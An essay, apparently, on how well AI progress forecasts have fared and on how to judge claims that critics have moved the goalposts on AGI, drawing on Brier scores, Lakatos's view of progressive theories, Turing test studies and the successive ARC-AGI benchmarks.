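| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

A single event can't show which forecaster had better judgment, since things with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Over many such events, the 60% forecaster scores better if more than 35% of them happen, and the 10% forecaster scores better if fewer do. Forecasters do best in the long run by reporting what they really believe. If the true chance is 60%, exaggerating to 90% worsens the average score from 0.24 to 0.33.

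On the Olympiad gold, Christiano's 8% forecast scores 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% forecast scores 0.71. Both scores are bad, and the gap between them is too small to be much evidence of whose view of AI was better.

The broadest recent record is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scores 18 months of forecasts. Todd made some of them in August 2025 as a member of LEAP, a forecasting panel.

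| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
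| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. According to Todd, a forecaster would have done quite well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

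The FrontierMath forecast would have been hard to resolve if the result had been closer. Epoch corrected the benchmark's faulty problems in June 2026, so the 94% comes from a different set of questions than the one Todd had in mind. Todd had also predicted 97% by 2030, which even an accurate model probably couldn't have reached on the old version. But the 32% forecast was too low even without the correction, because GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 52.4% on the old version in April.

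Todd blames part of the error on treating percentage points as equal steps. Near the bottom of a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd was also unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and therefore often chose a number between the fast trend and the slow one.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers had a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and by December Claude models had helped to settle another, the Riemann hypothesis. If either counts, Todd's forecast has a Brier score of 0.86.

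These misses don't prove that today's forecasts are also too slow. Most of them depend on how fast AI improved in general, so they are closer to one large error than to many independent ones. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell which forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

Some forecasts expected progress too soon. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 predictions, and only the Olympiad gold had come true. The other four wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents in 2025 and become smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most high-profile predictions, so its 20% success rate isn't typical of AI forecasts.

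Its list and Todd's are nonetheless consistent. Forecasts of benchmark scores were usually too low, while the high-profile predictions about jobs and the wider world were premature. Todd correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

### Claims that nothing could refute

The predictions that turned out wrong were at least clear enough to test, unlike many confident claims about AI from both sceptics and enthusiasts.

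Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists forecasts for 2029 that users can bet on. One is that "pure" large language models will still hallucinate. A single invented fact would be enough to confirm it, and if a model stopped hallucinating, a sceptic could say it was no longer pure. Another is that human experts will still far outclass AI in "plenty of jobs". The list also has a forecast that can turn out wrong: driverless taxi rides will be available in less than half of the world's cities with more than 100,000 people.

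Marcus's own standard for AGI is an intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". That may describe the goal well, but it doesn't set a score at which Marcus would have to concede. The task lists are much better in this respect, even with the disputes over what counts as Pulitzer-caliber.

Enthusiasts avoid commitments too. Marcus complains of whole essays about the effects of AGI that never define it. His *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* quotes Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. The AI Forecast Ledger counted this as a miss. But Musk gave a date without a test for "smarter", so a defender could point to subjects in which AI already knew more than any person.

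The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine forecasts with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), contrasts this with the definition that LEAP gives its forecasters, which requires an AGI to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. LEAP's median date was 2050. It's impossible to tell how much of the 23-year gap comes from different views of AI and how much from different definitions of AGI.

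Benaich's report grades its earlier forecasts. Of the previous year's ten, it counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. It also has a sensible rule that a forecast with several conditions has to meet all of them. But "partly correct" leaves half the forecasts without a clear result. Splitting a forecast's conditions into separate claims, each with its own probability, would avoid this.

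If a claim about AI fits every possible result, no result can support it. A sceptic who says that AI doesn't really understand experiments should be able to name something that AI will fail to do next year as a result, and an enthusiast who says that AGI is close should be able to name something that it will do. A vague claim can still be true, and some important ideas about AI may be hard to test.

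Getting a probability for such a claim is now easier than writing the question. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, for which a team of superforecasters would charge thousands of dollars and take weeks. Alexander also complains that prediction markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". A better forecaster can't fix that, because someone still has to write a question whose answer both sides will accept.

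## Judging whether the goalposts have moved

Most arguments about human-level AI don't start from a written bet or forecast. A machine does something that people associate with intelligence, sceptics say it doesn't count, and someone accuses them of moving the goalposts. In Scientific American, Béchard recalls a friend arguing that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, and that we disagree only because our standards have risen. This doesn't show that anyone abandoned a standard, because nobody in 1995 had set "it would impress us" as one, though the friend may well be right about how people would have reacted.

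### The charge, premise by premise

The usual accusation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Critics said that doing task X takes human-level intelligence.
2. A machine now does X.
3. The critics deny that this shows human-level intelligence.
4. Therefore they never sincerely held their standard.

The critics who object at different times may not be the same people. Suppose 100 sceptics are split into five groups of 20, and each group has a different test for human-level AI: winning at chess, labelling photographs, resolving Winograd schemas, passing professional exams or planning a household's day. Machines then pass the first four tests. If everyone keeps their word, 80 sceptics concede and stop writing sceptical articles, while the other 20 keep writing about household planning. Anyone who reads only sceptical articles will think the standard has moved from chess to household planning,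 although no sceptic changed their own standard.

Accusing someone of moving the goalposts requires a dated statement from a named person. According to Scientific American, Hofstadter argues that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever machines reach them. But he had already dismissed the Winograd schemas as a test of understanding in 2011, so he didn't have to change his position when programs mastered them in 2019. Davis, who had written some of the schemas, did change his position, and said so in print.

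The first premise also leaves open whether X was supposed to be proof or only a sign. Someone who says that AI lacks common sense because it fails the schemas has made them a necessary test, and can consistently deny that a pass is sufficient. But a pass should still change their mind a little. Confidence before a test has to equal the average of confidence after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is:

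P(human-level) = P(pass) × P(human-level | pass) + P(fail) × P(human-level | fail)

The chances after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the starting chance. In the earlier example with a 10% starting chance, the average is 0.365 × 26% + 0.635 × 0.8%, or 10%. So if a fail lowers the chance, a pass has to raise it. A critic who spent years citing AI's failures at X can't dismiss its success as meaningless unless they have learned something about how it succeeded.

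The second premise fails if the machine didn't meet the stated conditions. Eugene Goostman's five-minute conversations, for example, had no bearing on Kurzweil's bet.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can sincerely hold a standard and then discover that it was a bad one. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 gives an example from a seminar on AI companions. A student had close online friends known only through text, and it seemed that an AI could offer the same thing. Thinking about AI friends made the student notice an unstated assumption that the friends would meet if one of them travelled nearby. The student hadn't invented this assumption to exclude machines, since it had been part of the friendships all along.

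A good reason for changing a standard would make sense no matter who had passed the test. One such reason is finding the test's answers in the training data. Another is Chollet's argument that developers can use more training data to raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalize. He published it in 2019, before language models did well on professional exams.

Critics and their opponents may also be answering different questions. When the psychologist Steven Pinker was asked whether a better successor to GPT-3 would lead people to move the goalposts, he separated a scientific question, whether people think the way such models do, from an engineering one, whether making the models bigger is the way to build humanlike AI. A model that can't understand language is a bad theory of the human mind, but one that can might still work quite differently from a person.

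### The case that human-level AI is already here

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argued that the chatbots of the time were already AGI. Earlier programs did only what their builders had trained them to do, whereas these models could attempt any task described to them. They covered a wide range of topics, tasks, languages and media, and could pick up a new task from a few examples. The essay compares them with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose. On this view, the 2023 models had already crossed the threshold for AGI, and today's models are better AGIs.

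"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" gives four reasons why people won't say that AGI has arrived: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the doubts about tests bear on whether the critics are right, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly share them. Like Chollet, they think that passing an exam shows less about a model's ability than about a person's. They object to critics who demand that an AGI also be built in a particular way, for example with explicit symbols. A test should be enough, they say, "and if it is not, the test should be amended". By that standard, critics may change the test, provided the new one is also about what the system can do.

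The essay had said that leading models could competently do "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided the task can be posed in words and its results can be measured. Marcus (2023) rejected this claim within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, and later called it an attempt to fit the definition of AGI to whatever AI happened to be doing. Marcus's two counterexamples were writing a biography without inventing facts and playing grandmaster-level chess without illegal moves. The podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) described the essay as "a maze of hype and moving goalposts", so by then each side was accusing the other of moving the goalposts.

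Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, academics at the University of California San Diego, made a more careful version of the case in *Nature* in early 2026. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they start by removing requirements that people don't meet either. No person knows everything or can do every mental task, and people have false memories. They also argue that a body isn't needed, since Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

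They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the middle includes Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that AI had reached the first two and that very few people ever reach the third. In Chen's summary, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

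The main question is whether the same evidence means the same thing for a person and a machine. Chen and his co-authors want to judge AI as we judge people, from a series of increasingly impressive performances. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who agree with their conclusion, had already raised the main objection, that we learn more from a person's exam result because we know what other abilities usually come with it. The way to answer this objection is to test those other abilities, such as doing an ordinary week's work, and AI does less well on those tests.

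Two replies question whether the debate can make progress in this form. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) says we first have to settle what intelligence is and how anyone could know that a machine has it. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so AI might have it in one sense but not in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines the assumption behind much of this debate, that minds can be ranked on a single scale with humans as the reference point. If they can't, there is no single standard of human-level intelligence to raise or lower.

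*Quacks, Ergo Duck* (Pesce, 2026) makes a much bolder claim, that the difficulty of testing AI is itself proof of AGI. Psychologists have struggled to measure human general intelligence for 150 years, and Pesce argues that evaluators now struggle with AI because they too are trying to measure general intelligence.

The comparison with people is fair up to a point, since nobody has a perfect test of human intelligence either. But tests fail for many other reasons. The ImageNet contest saturated in 2017 because programs had become very good at labelling photographs, though they could do nothing else. SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful partly because many of its tests rejected correct answers. The failure of a test is therefore weak evidence about the intelligence of the machines that took it.

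### Lakatos's test

Scientists have a similar problem when a theory makes a wrong prediction. They can often save the theory by changing a related assumption, which may be sensible or may be an excuse. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, proposed telling the difference by judging the series of versions of a theory rather than a single version. The series is progressive if each new version predicts something surprising that the last one didn't, and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. The worst kind of change, which Lakatos called a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation", only redescribes the failure.

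When Uranus departed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune by pointing a telescope there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos used Marxism as an example of the opposite. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialized society, and they explained why it happened in Russia only after the fact.

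gus1365199 suggests using this distinction for AI, and it works well with one adjustment. A definition of intelligence doesn't predict anything by itself, so whoever changes it has to attach a claim about what AI will do. Take two critics in 2019, just after a program had mastered the Winograd schemas. One says it relied on patterns in the wording and will do much worse on sentences rewritten to remove them. The other says it doesn't really understand. The first critic could turn out to be wrong next week. The second has only found a new description of the same result.

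To decide whether someone has moved the goalposts, and whether they were right to:

1. Name the person or organisation, and find what they said before the result.
2. Work out whether they treated success as proof of human-level ability, as evidence for it, or only as something AI couldn't do yet.
3. Check whether the machine met their conditions. If it didn't, the old standard still stands.
4. Ask for the reason behind the change, and whether it would have been a good reason before the result.
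5. Ask for a new prediction, with a date, about systems that meet the old standard.
6. Wait for the outcome, and count the misses as well as the hits.

The prediction in step 5 has to be surprising. "AI will do badly on my next benchmark" counts for very little if the designer keeps only tasks that AI fails. The verdict is also provisional, because a critic with no new prediction today may have one next year. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein supplied a better one.

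### The Turing test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People often mistake this forecast for the test's pass mark.

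Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a series of Turing tests. In the first two, each judge talked to one partner, either a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that GPT-4 fell short of people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they counted a slightly better result as a pass, although real people still did better. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they used a stricter format closer to Turing's, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person.

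| Year | Model | Judges took the model for a human | Judges took the person for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% |
| 2025 | LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |

The persona was a set of instructions to play a human character with a particular way of writing. With it, GPT-4.5 met any reasonable reading of Turing's standard for a five-minute game. Without the persona, judges still identified GPT-4.5 as the machine only 64% of the time, so Turing's forecast of 70% or less also came true, about 25 years late. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did not meet that threshold, because judges identified it correctly 77% of the time.

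Turing seems to have meant a pass in the imitation game to settle the matter. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and offered the game in its place. He worried that the game was unfair to machines, because one that thought very differently from people might fail, but he said this needn't trouble anyone if a machine could play well. Someone who accepted his reasoning and now objects only that GPT-4.5 doesn't really think has moved the goalposts.

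Jones and Bergen haven't moved the goalposts. They now say that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems, but they had already written about its "known limitations as a test of intelligence" in 2023, when the best model was still failing. The judges in that study mostly cited writing style (35%) and social or emotional traits (27%) as their reasons. If judges go by manner, changing a model's manner should change its score a great deal, even when its knowledge and reasoning stay the same. Two years later, persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score, which is the sort of result needed to meet Lakatos's test. Ability still matters, since LLaMa did worse than GPT-4.5 with the same instructions.

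In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing the mathematical and logical intelligence that Turing was imagining. Turing's own paper makes this account of his view doubtful. In its sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits about 30 seconds before answering 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing also expected that a machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a person naturally would. Imitating human weakness seems to have been part of the game from the start, and anybody could have given that in 1950 as a good reason to doubt the game as a test of intelligence.

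Other critics point to the easy test conditions. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the conversations lasted a few minutes, in text, with strangers who weren't chosen for their skill at exposing machines, and that more experienced judges did better. If these critics are right, machines will fail in longer games against better judges. Jones and Bergen tested part of this prediction in a replication with 15-minute conversations, and models could still pass. Kurzweil's two-hour version would be a much better test of the critics' claim, and anyone relying on that claim should say now what they will conclude if a machine passes.

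### ARC-AGI and its successive versions

ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice as AI caught up, but it doesn't seem to have moved the goalposts, because it had announced this policy beforehand. When o3 did well on version 1, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result a breakthrough but said it wasn't proof of AGI, which ARC Prize had, by its own count, already said dozens of times that year. Version 2 had been in preparation since 2022. When version 3 came out, ARC Prize again said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The stated aim of the series is to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so we should expect a new version whenever AI closes the old gap.

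In Lakatos's terms, ARC Prize protects Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, which has stayed the same since 2019, and changes the benchmarks around it. gus1365199 considers the series progressive because each version specifies a new ability that AI is supposed to lack, such as exploring an unfamiliar game. gus1365199 made that judgment when the best models scored under 1% on version 3, and scores were that low at launch partly because of how ARC Prize chose the games.

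ARC Prize's predictions about later results are better evidence, and their record is mixed. In December 2024 it expected o3 to score below 30% on version 2, even with a lot of computing, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. The first prediction held up, since leading models were still below 5% the following May. The second looks too high, since paid testers averaged about 53%, though "a smart person" may mean someone well above average. Its forecast that people would stay more efficient than AI on version 3 failed within six months.

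ARC Prize itself published the failed hypothesis and described Astra as meaningful progress towards generalization. This was the honest response, because ARC Prize had treated scores near zero as a sign of a large gap and so had to treat a score near 100% as a sign that the gap had shrunk.

ARC-AGI-4 could be a bigger change than the previous versions were. ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself, and open-ended innovation. Both abilities are important, but most people couldn't do well on a test of either. If ARC-AGI-4 drops the rule that ordinary people must find the tasks easy, failing it will no longer show that a system is below human level. Anyone who then cited a low score as proof that AGI was still missing would have moved the goalposts, regardless of what ARC Prize said.

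### Can Chollet's criterion be shown false?

In his analysis of o3, Chollet also wrote that we'll know AGI has arrived when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible". This criterion is attractive because it doesn't depend on any one benchmark, so no developer can train for it.

A single task that is easy for people and hard for AI would refute the claim that AGI is here, but no failed search for such a task could prove the claim, because the designers may not have looked hard enough. Suppose they write 300 new puzzles of some kind and AI solves them all. They can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of puzzles like these. But if there are a million possible puzzles, it could still fail nearly ten thousand of them.

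The criterion also needs limits on which tasks count. When Marcus listed things that people could do and AI couldn't, readers supplied more, and Marcus reported that "the nose-picking challenge remains unsolved". If physical tasks count, a system without hands can never be an AGI, however intelligent it is. Some on-screen tasks may also be easy for people only because of quirks of human eyesight. Computers, in turn, can do many sums that people can't, but few would conclude that people lack general intelligence.

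Setting a limit on the search would make the criterion testable. For example, ARC Prize could invite ten independent teams to spend six months looking for on-screen tasks that at least nine in ten adults can learn within ten minutes. If no team found 50 that the best public AI usually failed, ARC Prize would agree that the criterion had been met. These numbers are arbitrary, and a sceptic could choose larger ones, but only before the search began. ARC Prize could also publish how many candidate tasks its designers reject for each one that AI still fails. If that number rose from two to two thousand, the gap would be closing, even if it never closed completely.

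Such a search is more urgent now that Astra has nearly perfect scores on version 3 with the provider adapter. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra an AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. That is a fair reason for doubt, but by Chollet's criterion, the doubt should be supported with new tasks that people find easy and Astra doesn't.

### A definition of AGI made easier

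In 2023 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped coin the term AGI, wrote that AGI was probably not far off. By AGI he meant doing better than a typical human at virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He added that some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it, which he said "just shows how much progress has been made!"

Marcus replied that his own goalposts had not moved and that Legg had lowered the bar, like dropping a basketball rim from 10 feet to 7. Marcus says that Legg had accepted his definition the year before, including its demand for human-level reliability. Two of the five tasks Marcus offered Musk at about that time were beyond ordinary untrained people.

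A charge of moving the goalposts requires a named person and an earlier statement, and Marcus supplies both. Marcus is also right that "typical" people are an easier standard than experts. But Marcus describes Legg's standard as beating untrained people on "many tasks", when Legg had written "virtually all", which is far harder. A system that made up facts when summarizing a film would fail Legg's definition too, because most people can describe a film without inventing scenes. Marcus also argues that an AGI should get arithmetic right every time, as a calculator does. This is stricter than requiring reliability comparable to a person's, so Marcus's own standard had risen a little.

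Marcus also accuses OpenAI of redefining AGI in economic terms. In February 2023 the company wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans", while its charter sets an economic standard. But the charter dates from 2018, which counts against the charge, because that was years before anyone could have adopted an economic standard to make existing chatbots qualify as AGI.

The charge of moving the goalposts fits a later proposal much better. According to a report in The Information that Marcus cites, OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as $100 billion in profits. Marcus notes that the iPhone would have met that definition long ago. The figure may have made sense in a contract between two companies, because accountants can check profits, but as a definition of AGI it fails step 5 of the procedure. We can expect a system that learns as well as a person to cope with an unfamiliar game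 or a new job, but we can't infer any such ability from its owner's profits. The definition also isn't reliably easier to meet, since a company that gave away a human-level system would never qualify.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also predicted that people decades from now will recognize the models of 2023 as the first AGIs. That is a prediction about how people will use the term "AGI". Turing similarly predicted that by the end of the twentieth century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".
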